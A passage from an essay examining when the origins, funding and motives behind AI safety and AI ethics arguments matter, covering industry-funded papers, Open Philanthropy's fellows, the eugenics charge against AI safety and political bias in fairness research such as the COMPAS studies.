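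*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* (2025) found that industry-funded AI papers have a growing citation impact and are more insular than papers without such funding. This doesn't show whether their conclusions favour the funder. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) complains about a paper on evidence-based AI policy. Five of that paper's seventeen authors, including Meta's vice president of AI research, had undisclosed ties to companies. Those ties don't show that the paper's advice was bad, but readers can't allow for an interest they don't know about.

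### Deciding who decides

Origins and motives matter most when the question is who should have power. A judge who owns shares in a company should not hear its case, and nobody has to prove she would rule unfairly. Stretton made this kind of objection to the Horizon fellows in Congress. Open Philanthropy replied that its donors weren't trying to make money, which defended their sincerity but didn't answer his objection.

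Srinivasan describes a line of critics, including Nietzsche and Foucault, who care less about whether an idea is true than about what it does. They ask of our ideas, "whose power do they help entrench?" One of her examples is the historian Samuel Moyn, who argues that the language of human rights has helped to legitimise Western intervention and, by requiring only that everyone have enough, has allowed inequality to grow. The philosopher John Tasioulas objects that one could as easily blame justice or love for failing to transform the world. Srinivasan answers that Moyn is explaining the idea's success, which he thinks depended partly on its usefulness to powerful people, rather than blaming the idea.

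Gebru and Torres's argument about accountability has the same form, since they say that talk of extinction lets AI companies pose as humanity's guardians. To show that such talk spread for this reason, they need more than evidence that the companies benefit. Effects come after their causes, as Srinivasan notes, so a benefit explains an idea's success only if people promoted the idea to produce that benefit, or if some process selected the idea because of the benefit, as evolution keeps useful traits.

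Donors could be selecting people for their views, and Open Philanthropy's invitation to applicants who shared its interest in catastrophic risks is modest evidence that they were. But its staff appear to have chosen people who agreed with them about the danger, which is different from choosing people who were useful to OpenAI. OpenAI also opposed SB 1047, a bill many safety advocates wanted.

None of this bears on whether AI systems are dangerous. If they are, who controls them matters more, so anyone who believes Amodei's warnings has a strong reason to look into his company's finances.

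### "AI safety has eugenic roots"

The genealogy is only partly sound, but even if every link held, it would not show that the chance of extinction is low. Galton also developed correlation and regression, and his follower Karl Pearson, another committed eugenicist, built much of modern statistics. ProPublica used regression to examine COMPAS, and its findings about Black defendants are no worse for that. If ancestry were the standard, DAIR's Rockefeller money would count against it too.

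Eugenic ancestry would be a good reason to look for assumptions that people inherited without noticing. Removing a suspect assumption from an argument shows whether the conclusion depends on it. Wiener's worry about a machine with the wrong purpose passes this test, since it doesn't involve improving human beings. Bostrom's "crunch" fails, because staying human is a catastrophe only to someone who hoped for posthumans.

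The charge is most relevant to who should have power. Many safety advocates want advanced AI to follow human values, and somebody will have to decide whose values those are. A person who ranks people's worth by IQ would be a bad choice to make that decision, even if they were right about the danger. But this objection depends on what that person believes now. Neither Huxley's membership of the Eugenics Society nor an old mailing list to which the person never wrote is evidence of that.

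### "AI ethics is politically motivated"

This claim is about living people, so it doesn't depend on tracing ideas back to their origins, and many ethics scholars would accept some version of it. Their politics could skew the published research, much as unpublished trials skew the evidence in medicine. Researchers on the left probably look hardest for harm to the groups they worry about, and may be slower to write up a system that turned out to be fair. Each study could be sound, but together they could make software look more discriminatory than it is. Researchers who expected different results would help, but Laufer and colleagues found hardly any at FAccT.

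Political motives also matter for recommendations, which depend on values as well as findings. They matter too when a study relies on the researchers' own judgement of what counts as "harmful", because an outsider can't easily recheck that judgement.

Origins and motives matter much less when outsiders can check the calculation. ProPublica published its data on COMPAS, and Chouldechova's mathematical identity holds regardless of anyone's politics. People who want to end discrimination also have a reason to get the facts right, because they need to know where it happens. A campaigner who needs donations may still be tempted to find more of it than there is.
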